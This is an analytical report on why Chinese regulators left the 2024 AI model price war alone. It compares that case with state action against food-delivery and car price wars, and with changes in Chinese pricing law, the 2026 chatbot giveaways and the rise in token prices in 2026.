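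Price Law cases fall outside the report. A different SAMR department handles pricing and unfair competition at national level, and under the penalty rules the authorities where an offence occurs normally decide the penalty, so a small local case could have escaped notice. Around the time of the price war, the national department published a commentary, dated 11 May 2024, on new rules against unfair competition online, *关于《网络反不正当竞争暂行规定》的解读*. The abuses it gives as reasons for the rules include imitation, false advertising, defamation of competitors, fake orders and the taking of data, but not low prices.

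SAMR was busy with other priorities. According to *反垄断领域 2024年度盘点* (2025), the law firm 汉坤's review of the year, antitrust enforcement focused on sectors that affect people's daily lives, while supervision of internet platforms stayed fairly steady. SAMR's director, Luo Wen, had written in January 2024 that market regulators should avoid heavy penalties for small faults. He was writing about enforcement in general, but his remark hardly encouraged officials to bring an uncertain case against some of the country's leading technology companies.

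### The advice from CCID

The longest known state-linked assessment from 2024 is the CCID analysis by 王 and 王. They wrote it after 30 May, when the main cuts were over. They warned about the risk to start-ups and, more broadly, that losing such companies could make Chinese AI less innovative.

王 and 王 saw this danger as short-term and expected benefits later. In the medium term, cheap models would let more companies develop and test applications. One yuan already bought enough tokens for more than a million Chinese characters. They compared the fall in model prices to that of mobile data, which went from as much as 10,000 yuan per gigabyte to about 1 yuan over successive network generations, while WeChat, Douyin and live-streaming grew. In the long term, these applications would need computing power, and customers would pay cloud companies for customised models and data security. The comparison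 is a reasonable account of how demand can grow, but it leaves out how much the phone networks invested before prices fell and whether anyone sold data at a loss.

They also largely accepted the companies' claims about costs. For example, they repeated the figure that Baidu's inference cost had fallen to 1 percent of its original level, but did not ask whether each new price covered the remaining cost, the first question in preparing a dumping case.

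They advise guiding companies from competing on price to competing on technology. They describe both kinds of competition with the verb *juan*, from the same word as *neijuan*, or involution, so the idea was in use around the ministry before the country's leaders took it up. They recommend more research on basic model designs, better datasets, and meetings between AI developers and potential customers. They also call for more support for start-ups, and for independent tests of model performance so that buyers can compare products on more than price. They do not ask the state to stop the cuts, set a minimum price or punish anyone.

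This advice came from a think tank and does not commit MIIT, let alone SAMR. MIIT also promotes the industry, so its think tank's optimism is unsurprising. The advice does show that concern about a price war need not lead to calmer competition. Companies that followed it would have put more money and effort into building better models, where a race would be most dangerous, and 王 and 王 suggested no limit on that.

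### State media and the people they quoted

China Daily's coverage was mostly favourable, but it quoted no one who spoke for a regulator. In Fan's article of 23 May, Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences attributed the price cuts to better algorithms and computing power, and expected the cuts to help businesses become more efficient. Zhao Gang, who runs a consultancy, predicted faster growth and more innovation. Zou Debao of CCID Consulting, a market research company linked to the think tank, was critical, and expected start-ups' margins to shrink and the large developers to strengthen their dominant positions. The pricing and monopoly laws were meant to prevent similar effects, but the article mentioned neither law.

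A month later the newspaper linked the price war to competition with the United States. Executives of leading start-ups, who had their own products to promote, told Cheng that the price war would greatly speed up the launch of more advanced Chinese models and help close the gap with American ones. On 1 July, *How price cuts will push firms to embrace AI, digitalization* (Fan, 2024), a reporter's column, described the cuts as a way to spread generative AI. It ended with Zou's warning, which had not changed since May, and still contained no call for officials to act.

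The sharpest criticism in the state press came from an outside contributor in early August, days after a Politburo meeting called for preventing "involution-style" competition. In *人工智能研发应绕开“烧钱”大坑*, a column for the Chinese-language Global Times, Chen Jing (2024) warned AI companies against such competition. Chen, a researcher at a private society for technology and strategy, argued that cloud companies that sell at a loss for long periods keep newcomers out and damage their own future, and that customers get used to low prices and then refuse to pay fair ones.

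Chen did not name the May cuts or ask for an investigation. The column cited Alibaba Cloud's decision to raise a fee in its internet domain name auctions from 69 yuan to 99 or 199 as a sign that prices were becoming more reasonable. That fee is weak evidence about the price of tokens, which was still falling. The argument about habits was stronger, since a developer whose customers expect free models may find it hard to charge for them later. But it was one commentator's argument, and the newspaper did not keep to it. In January 2025, after Alibaba had cut the price of an image-reading model by 85 percent, Global Times' *Chinese tech giants continue to slash prices of LLMs* (2025) was again favourable to price cuts. Liu Gang, an economist at Nankai University, told the newspaper that changes in demand, competition and policy support had led to the cuts, and he welcomed their effect on businesses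 of all sizes.

### Four explanations for the inaction

Each of the likely explanations for the regulators' silence leads to different expectations.

| Explanation | Expected in 2024 | Expected later |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap AI served policy | officials tolerate or welcome the cuts | AI is spared even when regulators act on other price wars |
| The cuts broke no clear rule | no penalties, though warnings remain possible | officials act once an offence is easier to prove |
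| Involution was not yet a priority | no action before July | warnings to AI companies after July |
| The agencies were slow or divided | delay or conflicting signals | a late case or an open dispute |

The weak legal case explains well why regulators fined nobody, but not why they gave no public warning, since SAMR sent letters to car companies over mere risks. Officials may have found the rules inadequate. *Amendment Bill of the PRC Pricing Law (Draft for Comments)* (Mok, 2025) notes that the NDRC and SAMR proposed a revision of the Price Law in July 2025 that dealt with below-cost dumping. But that proposal came after a year of price wars in many industries, so it cannot show what officials thought about token prices in May 2024.

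Timing explains regulators' inaction in May better than their inaction later in the year. The Politburo named involution as a problem in July, so if regulators had been waiting for that, they should have warned the AI companies in the autumn. But Alibaba cut prices again in September and December, and no public warning followed. Defenders of the timing explanation can reply that an agency needs time to turn a slogan into action. Luo's statements from August and September 2024, reprinted in the bureau's report, are mainly about local protectionism and the national market and do not mention involution. The NDRC and SAMR did not announce joint measures against disorderly price competition until October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Regulators Unveil Measures to Rein in Price Wars* (2025).

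Dominance cases are slow, which can explain why there was no quick decision. Of the three 2024 cases that the bureau's report describes in detail, the fastest, against a water company, took a year from the opening of the investigation. The case against the seller of financial data took 17 months, and one against a gas company took more than five years. A formal case opened in late May 2024 would probably have ended in mid-2025 or later. But regulators can summon companies within days, and people around the government had noticed the price war. By 21 June, China Electronics News, a newspaper under MIIT, had run a headline about the industry's heated discussion of the cuts.

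Division among agencies is harder to test. Chen and Dong describe conflicts between antitrust officials, who may want companies to share data, and sector regulators, who may restrict its movement for security reasons. Industrial policy adds another conflict when it favours particular companies. The Price Law leaves most penalties to local authorities, and the same local governments often finance AI companies. None of this evidence concerns a dispute over model prices. The public record would look the same whether MIIT had talked SAMR out of acting or SAMR had never wanted to act.

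Chen and Dong also argue that regulators should first study the market and prepare preventive measures, because large models are still at an early stage and rigid rules could raise costs and hold back innovation. Their article appeared a year after the price war and does not represent the government's view, but it shows that a competition lawyer could defend inaction on principle without believing the companies were blameless.

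The policy explanation, that regulators left prices alone because cheap AI was useful, best fits the reactions of 2024. State-linked writers recognised the danger to start-ups but still emphasised wider use of AI. Free models, the clearest example of pricing below cost, drew no known objection. The weak legal case also made it easier for regulators to do nothing. The explanation still lacks a supporting statement from SAMR or the NDRC, and favourable articles in China Daily are no substitute.

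### The 2026 programme for cheap computing

Later policy further supports this explanation. On 2 April 2026 MIIT released a plan to make computing power cheaper and easier to obtain for small and medium-sized businesses. The plan covers capacity for both training and running models, according to Trivium China's *MIIT launches campaign to get cheap computing power to SMEs* (2026). The ministry wants a national service system in place by the end of 2028. GMT8 Press' *The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes inclusive computing power* (2026) adds that the system should serve at least 10 of the 15 industry categories that China uses to classify smaller businesses.

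Much of the plan concerns supply. MLex's *China unveils plan to expand low-cost computing for SMEs by 2028* (2026) reports that telecom and cloud companies are to offer more capacity, standard products and flexible prices. The ministry also proposes "computing power banks", which pool and share capacity, and "computing power supermarkets". The Manila Times' *MIIT launches plan to boost computing power for SMEs, drive intelligent transformation* (2026) links the programme to the 2026–2030 five-year plan, which promises lower computing costs for small businesses. Low-cost computing had thus become a national goal. None of these measures requires companies to sell at a loss, and sharing idle machines can lower prices without causing losses.

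State media treated new price cuts as part of the same effort. In a June article, *算力普惠,赋能产业民生双升级*, the state news agency Xinhua (2026) welcomed DeepSeek's price cut for V4-Pro and similar cuts by Tencent Cloud. It cited experts who described the cuts as lasting savings from better technology rather than short-term promotions. It also gave official figures showing that daily use grew from 100 billion tokens in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026.

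Four days after the date of that article, MIIT and SAMR summoned carmakers suspected of irrational competition, including selling below cost, 环球网 reported. Involution had by then been an official concern for almost two years, and MIIT was trying to stop a price war in one industry while promoting low prices in another. This is strong evidence against the idea that AI companies escaped intervention only because the campaign against involution had not yet begun.

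Regulators summoned the carmakers and left DeepSeek alone, but they would have done the same if they cared only about below-cost sales. The car industry's profit margin was only 4.1 percent in 2025, and many manufacturers were losing money on each car, while DeepSeek reportedly kept a gross margin above 80 percent in the months around its price cut. The difference in treatment therefore does not show that policy mattered more than law. A better test would be how regulators treat an AI service that loses money on a large scale, as ByteDance's free Doubao app did that spring.

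## Price wars the state did act against

China's three largest food-delivery platforms fought a subsidy war in 2025 that cost them about 173 billion yuan in profits, according to *外卖平台，不得如此“补贴”！* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CCTV. The whole industry at its peak had needed five years to earn that much. Regulators responded with summonses, an investigation and draft rules, and they also intervened in a price war among carmakers. These two cases show what officials do when they want a price war to end, how long they take and how much they achieve, which provides a standard for judging their silence about AI prices.

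### Food delivery

In May 2025 SAMR summoned JD.com, Meituan and Alibaba's delivery service, Ele.me. It told them to protect the rights of consumers and delivery riders, according to Caixin's *Beijing Pressures Internet Platforms to Rein in Cutthroat Competition* (2026). At a second meeting in July, SAMR told the same companies to compete rationally. In September its spokesperson, Wang Qiuping, said the platforms had made pledges after the talks and promised that SAMR would look more closely at subsidies that could distort prices (MLex's *China's SAMR vows tighter scrutiny of food delivery platforms over subsidy practices* (2025)).

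The July meeting did not stop the subsidies. CCTV puts the platforms' additional marketing costs from April to December 2025 at 156.8 billion yuan, and more than half of that period came after the meeting. The total does not show whether spending slowed towards the end of the year.

Regulators then took stronger measures. In December SAMR published a national standard on platform fees, promotions and the treatment of riders. *New rules for food delivery sector* (Cheng, 2025) reports that the standard was only a recommendation, but that Meituan, JD and Taobao immediately promised to follow it. On 9 January 2026 the State Council's antitrust office announced an investigation under the Anti-Monopoly Law into competition across the whole sector. The official notice, reprinted in NetEase's *美团、淘宝闪购、京东外卖,集体表态* (2026), said that platforms were squeezing the "real economy" by competing through subsidies,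 prices and control of user traffic.

The investigators found that platforms had used their capital to seize market share and had pressured merchants into promotions. On 17 June 2026 SAMR published ten draft rules on subsidies and invited comments for a month. According to Xinhua's *我国将规范外卖平台补贴行为* (2026), the rules would bar platforms from selling below cost, forcing merchants to join or pay for promotions, and using large, long-running subsidies to shut out competition. Platforms would also have to publish information about each campaign before and after it runs, including, according to CCTV, where the money came from.

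The rules on merchants address a harm that had no close equivalent in the AI price war, which is that merchants had to fund platforms' discounts. In one promotion that CCTV describes, a restaurant received 1.25 yuan for a portion of dumplings priced at 18 yuan. In another, merchants contributed 6 yuan to a discount while the platform added as little as 1 yuan. Alibaba and Baidu paid for their own model price cuts in May 2024. Rivals that matched the cuts lost revenue, but no third party had to fund the cuts.

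In April 2026, SAMR fined seven platforms a total of 3.6 billion yuan for letting unlicensed food sellers operate, according to *China regulatory update* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS. This was SAMR's largest penalty in the sector, but it did not concern prices. To prove the offence, officials had to check whether sellers had licences, but did not have to calculate anyone's costs or show that a company meant to destroy a competitor.

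The effect on what customers paid is uncertain. In June 2026, 13 months after the first summons, CCTV still said the subsidy war had to end. Xu Ke, a legal scholar at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told the broadcaster that the ten rules should end it. If Xu was right, it took a binding rule to end the war after more than a year of talks had failed to do so.

By then officials had also begun to act before a price war started. *北京市市场监督管理局约谈5家电商平台* (刘, 2026) reports that on 11 June 2026 Beijing's market regulator summoned Taobao, JD, Pinduoduo, Douyin and Xiaohongshu to head off involution during the "618" shopping festival. The regulator specifically complained about misleading advertising and unclear rules. Some platforms had advertised subsidies of "ten billion" without saying how much they would spend or what share merchants would pay.

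### Cars

In May 2025 leading carmakers made wide and deep price cuts, and others followed. National Business Daily's *价格战“退烧”倒计时？* (2026) counts more than 100 models with reductions, the largest over 50,000 yuan. On 31 May, when the price war had lasted more than two and a half years, the China Association of Automobile Manufacturers published an appeal against price wars "without a bottom line". MIIT endorsed the appeal and promised to do more against involution in the industry. Executives of Changan, Chery, NIO and other companies also declared support.

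In January 2026 departments of MIIT, the NDRC and SAMR called in makers of new-energy vehicles (mainly battery-electric cars and plug-in hybrids). They told the companies to resist disorderly price wars and said they would investigate costs and monitor prices more closely. SAMR also issued a pricing guide for the industry, under which a carmaker may not set its factory price below its production cost to drive out competitors or monopolise the market.

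When MIIT and SAMR summoned companies on 11 June 2026, they cited the Price Law, the existing regulation on dumping and the new guide. They did not name the companies, and two leading carmakers told National Business Daily that they had not been summoned. One executive said his company could not have been summoned because it was not fighting a price war.

Cui Dongshu, the secretary general of the China Passenger Car Association, told the newspaper that the price war worried people in the industry because the 4.1 percent profit margin of 2025 left manufacturers with less to spend on research and made lapses in quality more likely. Cui also said that dealers were selling cars for less than they had paid for them and that suppliers were suffering.

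Cui's association counts the models whose prices manufacturers cut. The figures below for 2024 and early 2025 are calculated from the year-on-year changes that National Business Daily reports.

| Period | All models with price cuts | Petrol | Battery-electric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 219 | 78 | 78 |
| 2025 | 177 | 52 | 73 |
| January to May 2025 | 81 | 19 | 36 |
| January to May 2026 | 77 | 32 | 22 |

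Price cuts became less common but did not stop. The number of models with cuts fell by 19 percent in 2025 and by another 5 percent in the first five months of 2026. In those five months, the number of battery-electric models with cuts fell by 14 while the number of petrol models with cuts rose by 13. Officials had concentrated on new-energy vehicles in January, so their pressure may have reduced cuts on those vehicles while price-cutting moved to petrol cars. However, companies with such thin margins may have been unable to cut prices further, and a count of models does not show how large the cuts were.

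| | Food delivery | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | subsidies in 2025 that hurt merchants and riders | a new round of cuts in May 2025, with thin margins |
| First official step | summons in May 2025 | MIIT's support for the industry appeal of 31 May 2025 |
| Later tools | second meeting, national standard, investigation, draft rules | joint meeting, pricing guide, summons |
| Effect | heavy subsidies continued through 2025 | fewer models with price cuts, especially electric ones in 2026 |

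### Changes in the law since 2024

Chinese regulators now have somewhat better legal tools for dealing with AI price cuts than they did in May 2024, though most of the new rules were written with other industries in mind. In their joint measures of October 2025, the NDRC and SAMR promised more cost investigations and closer supervision of prices. They also called price competition an important market mechanism and warned that in some industries bad products were driving out good ones (Bloomberg Government).

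The revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law took effect the same month. It forbids platforms from forcing merchants to sell below cost under the platforms' pricing rules. This restores a small part of the dumping ban that legislators removed from the law in 2017. The provision would not cover a developer that cuts the price of its own model.

In February 2026 SAMR issued antitrust guidelines for internet platforms that list selling below cost among eight areas of risk. *Antitrust in China*, a review by the law firm Gibson Dunn, notes that the guidelines are not legally binding. They explain how to comply with the Anti-Monopoly Law, so an accused developer could still argue that it did not dominate any market.

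A notice that the NDRC and SAMR issued in September 2026 deals with the harder problem of defining cost. According to Securities Times' *国家发展改革委、市场监管总局，联合印发！* (2026), officials start from what it costs a particular company to make a particular product, using audited accounts. If they cannot work that out, they take the industry average and allow for some margin below it. They also consider whether a company's factories are unusually idle, since idle capacity raises the cost of each unit.

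The notice applies to important industrial goods, so it does not cover tokens. A version for AI would have to specify how to count chip depreciation, research and idle processors.

The most important change, a revision of the Price Law, is still unfinished. On 20 September 2026 SAMR was promising to speed it up (CNR's *“价格战拼不出未来”* (2026)). On 16 October the State Council approved a draft amendment in principle and decided to send it to the national legislature (Yicai, 2026). The draft sets out how to identify improper pricing and how to penalize it. SAMR also wants to revise the separate regulation on dumping and have industry associations write standards for calculating costs (Beijing News' *市场监管总局全链条治理内卷式竞争* (2026)).

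Even a stricter law might leave most AI price cuts alone. *依法依规治理低价无序竞争* (2026), a November commentary on the amendment in the state-run newspaper Economic Daily, describes price cuts that come from technical progress and greater efficiency as a sign of a lively market. It condemns companies that ignore their costs to squeeze out competitors. DeepSeek's low prices would easily pass this test if its reported margins are correct, but a permanently free model would be harder to defend.

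### The NDRC's warning of August 2025

The government has applied the language of its anti-involution campaign to AI at least once, when the NDRC's Zhang Kailin warned provinces against "disorderly competition" at a briefing on AI+. Zhang did not say which part of the AI industry needed moderation. According to Fortune, President Xi had cautioned against excessive local spending on AI a month earlier, and officials wanted to avoid the overcapacity that had developed in electric vehicles.

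At the same briefing, the NDRC promised to make AI cheaper by continuing to issue vouchers that help companies pay for computing power and by trying out subsidies for consumers who buy AI products, according to Nurmamat's *China doubles down on AI*. The State Council had just set a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI-powered devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Low API prices helped with these goals at no cost to the government.

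The warning did not concern API prices, but it could indirectly affect competition between developers. If provinces build fewer data centres, developers may eventually have less computing power, though Zhang did not present that as an aim.

### The Lunar New Year giveaways of 2026

SAMR's interventions came closer to AI in February 2026, when it summoned several of the largest developers while they were spending heavily to attract chatbot users. Chinese internet companies traditionally hand out digital "red envelopes" of cash at the Lunar New Year, and in 2026 they tied these gifts to their AI apps. Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile — and begging for more users* (2026) contrasts this pursuit of users with American companies' emphasis on having the best technology.

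| Company | App | Start or main event | Giveaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Ernie assistant | late January | 500 million yuan |
| Tencent | Yuanbao | 1 February | 1 billion yuan |
| Alibaba | Qwen | 6 February | 3 billion yuan |
| ByteDance | Doubao | 16 February | 100,000 prizes, plus cash gifts of up to 8,888 yuan |

Caixin's *China's Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026) gives the amounts and dates for the first three companies, and The Information describes ByteDance's prizes, which included humanoid robots and electric cars. Some translated reports give sums ten times as large, but Asia Society converts Alibaba's 3 billion yuan to 410 million US dollars, which confirms the smaller figure.

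Each company used the money to encourage a different habit. Tencent brought its chatbot into chats between family and friends, ByteDance promoted Doubao during the widely watched Lunar New Year's Eve television gala, and Baidu relied on its search engine (Pekingnology's *China's Spring Festival AI war* (2026)). Alibaba paid people to let Qwen do their shopping. Customers ordered 10 million milk teas in the first nine hours, and Alibaba asked them through the app to pause, according to Oman Observer's *China’s AI freebies are a show of fear and greed*.

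On 13 February SAMR summoned Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance's Douyin, JD, Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale, Alibaba's fast-delivery service. It published a statement the next day. *China market regulator asks internet giants to avoid aggressive promotions* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the regulator told the companies to obey the laws on unfair competition, prices, consumer rights and e-commerce, to keep their promotions within the rules and to eliminate involution. Neither that report nor the translation in *The State Administration for Market Regulation interviewed platform companies such as Alibaba* (Wallstreetcn, 2026) mentions AI, chatbots or any of the apps.

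Some commentators linked the meeting to the AI "red envelope" promotions. CMS lists it under that heading but writes only that it "may have been related" to them. The list of companies is consistent with a meeting about either the AI promotions or food delivery. It includes all four companies in the table, and neither Baidu nor Tencent had been summoned with the food-delivery platforms in 2025. But it also includes JD, Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale, the main participants in the delivery war, which the State Council's antitrust office was then investigating.

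Alibaba's campaign was part of both contests because it promoted a chatbot by subsidising food and drink. SAMR probably had all holiday promotions in mind, including the AI giveaways, but its statement did not say so. Nor did SAMR tell developers which AI prices or subsidies it considered excessive.

The giveaways continued after the summons. ByteDance held its prize draw three days later, on Lunar New Year's Eve, when Doubao handled 1.9 billion interactions. Tencent's campaign and the main Qwen campaign ended the next day, 17 February, but Alibaba said that day that it would extend Qwen's promotions. Table.Media's *Subsidy battle* (2026) had concluded on 16 February that Beijing was letting the companies carry on for the time being. Nothing the companies announced suggests that they dropped plans for larger giveaways after the talks, though they may have done so.

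The sums were also small by the standards of food delivery. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu promised a total of 4.5 billion yuan, an amount the delivery platforms had spent on additional marketing about every eight days in 2025. Officials worried mainly about wasted money therefore had good reason to look at food delivery first.

### Which features predict intervention

The comparison below puts the API price war of 2024 and the giveaways of 2026 alongside the two sectors in which officials acted. The AI entries are partly judgements, because no regulator has published an assessment of either episode.

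| | Food delivery | Cars | AI API prices, 2024 | AI giveaways, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | millions of riders | many, in factories and at dealers | few at direct risk | few at direct risk |
| Suppliers | merchants paid for discounts | dealers and parts makers lost money | little known harm | little known harm |
| Product safety | unlicensed kitchens, poorer food | weaker quality control | little public concern | little public concern |
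| Falling prices | everyday spending | major purchases, overcapacity | a small cost for businesses | brief discounts |
| Strategic value | low | high | high | high |
| Known official action | repeated summonses, investigation, draft rules | meetings, pricing guide, summons | none | one summons that did not mention AI |

An industry's strategic importance alone is a poor predictor of whether the state will act against a price war. The government considers both electric vehicles and AI nationally important, yet it summoned carmakers and left model developers alone. Importance can even be a reason to intervene, if officials think a price war is using up money companies need for research. Cui made that argument about cars, and 王 and 王 of CCID had made a similar one about AI start-ups in 2024.

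Harm to people other than the competing companies fits the record of state intervention better. The People's Daily commentary *对“卷补贴”说不* (June 2026), on the draft delivery rules, stresses that the industry connects merchants, riders and consumers and so affects employment and household spending. Riders and restaurant owners are numerous and can complain to local officials. In the AI price war, the clearest losers were a handful of start-ups, and customers benefited.

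A case outside both sectors supports this explanation. SAMR made Huolala, a freight platform, stop using algorithms to push down what drivers earned per trip. Huolala's average commission fell from about 11 percent to 9 percent, which Beijing News says will save drivers more than 1.3 billion yuan a year. Huolala was not in a price war at the time, so the drivers' losses were apparently enough to make the regulator act.

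Falling prices may also matter. China has struggled with deflation, a general fall in prices that discourages spending and investment, and Fortune reports that overcapacity in industries such as electric vehicles contributed to it. Few households buy tokens, so even a 97 percent cut in their price hardly affects the general price level. Price wars in food delivery and cars have large effects on jobs, suppliers, safety and prices, while the AI price war has little effect on any of them. Two cases of intervention are too few to tell which of these effects mattered most.

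The People's Daily commentary also suggests a difference in timing. It accepts that a young platform may spend heavily to teach people a new habit and build a market, but argues that subsidies become harmful when the market stops growing and companies use them to take existing customers from each other. In May 2024 model use was growing very quickly. Even in 2026 the giveaways partly targeted older people and residents of smaller cities, who had been slower to take up AI. If officials share the newspaper's view, AI developers will lose this justification for subsidies once most potential users have a chatbot.

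### The reply that restraint comes late and lightly

Those who believe the state restrains AI rivalry can answer that it usually intervenes slowly and mildly, in AI as in other industries. Carmakers had been cutting prices for about 31 months when MIIT backed the industry appeal, and for 44 months when MIIT and SAMR summoned some of them. The AI price war began in May 2024, and SAMR summoned Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance's Douyin 21 months later. The car summons named no companies, so a warning that doesn't name AI would fit official practice, and it may be enough for companies that remember the platform campaign.

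The food delivery case weakens the first half of this reply. SAMR held its first talks in that sector in May 2025, the same quarter the platforms' extra spending began, so it can act quickly when it wants to. Even if curbing involution had become a priority by then, as defenders may say, that does not explain the silence about the AI price cuts of late 2024.

Officials also followed up in the other two sectors. When talks did not end the delivery subsidies, they opened an investigation and drafted rules. In the car industry, they first made an appeal, then issued a pricing guide and a summons. No comparable step on AI prices or giveaways had become public by November 2026. Two months after the February summons, MIIT announced its programme to make computing power cheaper for small businesses.

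Officials also do not seem reluctant to confront AI companies in general. According to CMS, on 27 April 2026 the NDRC prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, and told all parties to withdraw from the deal. The agency acted openly and named the company, although the case concerned control of technology rather than low prices.

The reply best describes February 2026, when SAMR probably did want to limit the AI giveaways. But the companies went on competing much as before. A public warning about API prices, or a cost investigation of a free AI app under the amended Price Law, would be much better evidence that the state had begun to restrain them.

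## How AI prices rose again in 2026

The average price of using a Chinese model nearly doubled between late 2025 and 2026. Scarce computing power and more expensive models explain the rise better than regulation does. No order to raise prices has come to light, and several developers made large new cuts in the same months. If regulators had caused the rise, it would be the best evidence yet for the restraint view, because it would mean that they had ended the price war, two years late.

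### What the average measures

On 23 October 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, and its partners published a study of model services based on monitoring data from January to August. In the study, the average domestic price rose 98 percent, from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026, according to 第一财经's *中国信通院：2026年词元服务价格明显回升* (2026). Typical foreign models released in 2026 averaged about 117.8 yuan, almost nine times the domestic average.

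Chinese news reports of the study give these prices without a unit. *Chinas KI-Modelle kosten 2026 fast doppelt so viel wie im Vorjahr* (Dobler, 2026) puts the 2026 average at about 1.80 euros per million tokens, which matches 13.46 yuan at roughly 7.5 yuan to the euro. The figure also fits list prices such as those in Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing*, where Qwen3.8-Max, one of the company's top models, costs 12 yuan per million input tokens and 36 yuan per million output tokens.

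CAICT calls its averages "normalised". The Paper (2026), a Shanghai news outlet, explains that the researchers converted the companies' different ways of charging to a common basis. The averages depend on how the researchers weighted input and output prices. For Qwen3.8-Max, the average is 24 yuan if the two are weighted equally and 18 yuan if there are three input tokens for every output token.

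An average of this kind can rise even if no company raises a price. Suppose four models cost 4, 6, 8 and 10 yuan, an average of 7. All four developers then halve their prices, and two new models enter the market at 30 and 40 yuan. The average doubles to 14 yuan, although everyone who stays with an old model pays half as much as before.

Something similar probably happened in China, because the models in the study changed greatly within months. By 2026, 95.7 percent of them could take in at least 200,000 tokens, up from fewer than one in five at the end of 2025, according to 凤凰网科技's *一天烧掉500万亿词元，价格还涨了近一倍* (2026). The newer models also wrote their answers about twice as fast. The two average prices therefore cover largely different products, and Zhu's finding that quality-adjusted prices fell by about half each year is compatible with CAICT's finding that the average doubled.

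The gap between Chinese and foreign prices is also hard to interpret. The foreign figure covers only new models that the researchers considered typical, but reports of the study describe no such limit for the Chinese average. If the Chinese average includes older and smaller models, the comparison exaggerates the price difference between similar products.

List prices can also differ from what customers pay. Wang Yuntao, a deputy chief engineer at CAICT's AI institute, writes in *词元该如何定价？* (2026) that some providers find 90 percent of a customer's input already in storage but bill as if they had found only 10 percent. At DeepSeek's 2024 list prices of 1 yuan per million tokens of new input and 0.1 yuan per million of stored input, this would raise the bill for a million input tokens from 0.19 yuan to 0.91 yuan. Wang also cites a press investigation in which the same model used up to ten times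 as many tokens on one platform as on another to solve the same arithmetic puzzle.

### Rises and cuts in the same year

Chinese developers raised prices early in 2026 and began cutting them again in May. In *AI for less*, Jiang (2026) describes the May and June cuts as a new price war.

| When (2026) | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| by June | Zhipu | three price rises for its GLM models |
| late May | DeepSeek | V4-Pro cut by 75% |
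| late May | Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.5 series cut by up to 99% |
| June | Tencent | Hy-MT2-Pro cut by nearly 70% |
| June | MiniMax | price of the new M3 models halved |
| June | Alibaba | 50% off Qwen3.7-Max during a shopping festival |
| June | ByteDance | a smaller Seedance video model at half the price of the standard version |

Prices changed direction again in the summer. In August, *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* (Chen, 2026) reported that leading developers were raising prices and introducing new commercial licences. CAICT's average for January to August combines all of these phases. 凤凰网科技 took the average as a sign that the price war had ended, but cuts of 75 and 99 percent in May make that doubtful.

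Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, cut its prices after DeepSeek did. Like the cloud companies in 2024, it had other businesses whose income could subsidize low model prices. Alibaba's June discount was only a promotion. In September Alibaba Cloud listed Qwen3.7-Max at 12 yuan for input and 36 yuan for output, and charged the same for its successor, Qwen3.8-Max. Customers who switched got a newer model, an improvement that average list prices do not reflect.

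Moonshot's Kimi K3 is among the more expensive models. Zhou's estimate of its chip costs works out to about 60 yuan per million tokens, more than four times CAICT's average price. Unless Moonshot can run K3 for far less than a company that rents chips, it has to charge much more than the average to avoid a loss.

The price rises of 2026 undid only a small part of the earlier fall. In early 2024, just before the price war, Alibaba's qwen-max cost 120 yuan per million input tokens, ten times what Qwen3.8-Max cost in September 2026.

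### Scarce computing power

Developers had trouble getting enough hardware to meet demand. *The AI token takeover in China* (2026), a Caixin article in The Business Times, reports that data centre construction had tightened the supply of processors, memory chips and cooling systems since August 2025. Some memory chips more than doubled in price, and manufacturers had already sold most of the coming year's output. In April, another CAICT study, *智能算力服务研究报告（2026年）* (2026), described exponential growth in demand for AI computing and difficulty in matching supply to it.

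A developer with too few chips gains little from a price cut, because it cannot serve the new customers. If it raises its price, customers with less valuable tasks leave and free up capacity for the others. It can also charge less at quiet times to move work out of the busy hours, as DeepSeek did with its night discounts in early 2025.

The monitoring data are consistent with a shortage. Chinese models took an average of 0.78 seconds to begin an answer in 2025 and 1.26 seconds in August 2026. According to Wang, CAICT's own standard for a good commercial service is 0.9 seconds at most. The study attributes the longer wait to larger models, longer texts and more requests, all of which use more computing power.

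A shortage affects some developers more than others. An unnamed technician told Global Times that DeepSeek's V4 models need only 27 percent of the computing power of the previous generation. If so, the same chips can handle 3.7 times as many tokens, which would let DeepSeek cut its price while others raised theirs. The 73 percent saving is close to the 75 percent price cut. But V4 was just as efficient at launch, so efficiency does not explain why DeepSeek waited until late May to cut the price. Zhipu's API business had a much thinner margin, which left less room to absorb higher hardware costs.

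### AI agents

AI agents increased demand for tokens. TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026) explains that a single instruction to an agent can trigger several calls to a model. Li Boxun, chief technology officer of the computing company Infinigence AI, told Caixin that the average exchange grew to about 10,000 tokens when reasoning models spread and to more than 50,000 in 2026.

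By a rough calculation, a typical exchange rose from about 0.07 yuan in late 2025 (10,000 tokens at the average price) to about 0.67 yuan in 2026 (50,000 tokens). Most of this tenfold increase came from using more tokens. Token use in China still nearly quadrupled between December 2025 and June 2026. When price and quantity rise together, demand has usually grown faster than supply. A price floor imposed by regulators, by contrast, would have given customers a reason to use less.

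Customers may accept higher bills because agents do more valuable work. 欧阳 and 黄 (2026) argue in *词元(Token)经济的内涵特征、基本规律与发展策略* that the value of a token increasingly depends on its use, which splits prices into tiers. A company will pay more for tokens that find a fault in its software than for tokens that answer a casual question.

The same division appeared outside China. In June the Daiwa Institute of Research, a Japanese think tank, reported that basic chat remained free or cheap, while providers increasingly charged by use, or required expensive plans, for their best models and for automated work (*エージェント化が迫る AI コストの二極化*, 2026). It gave the spread of agents as one reason. CAICT also found that foreign prices rose in 2026. Chinese regulators do not set those prices, so at least part of the rise must have had causes not specific to China.

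### Quality and investors

Developers can charge more for better models only if customers notice the difference. Jiang quotes analysts at Bank of America Securities who in June saw "limited capability gaps" between established Chinese developers. With models so similar, few developers could ignore DeepSeek's price cut. Quality therefore explains high prices for new models with a clear advantage better than it explains a general price increase.

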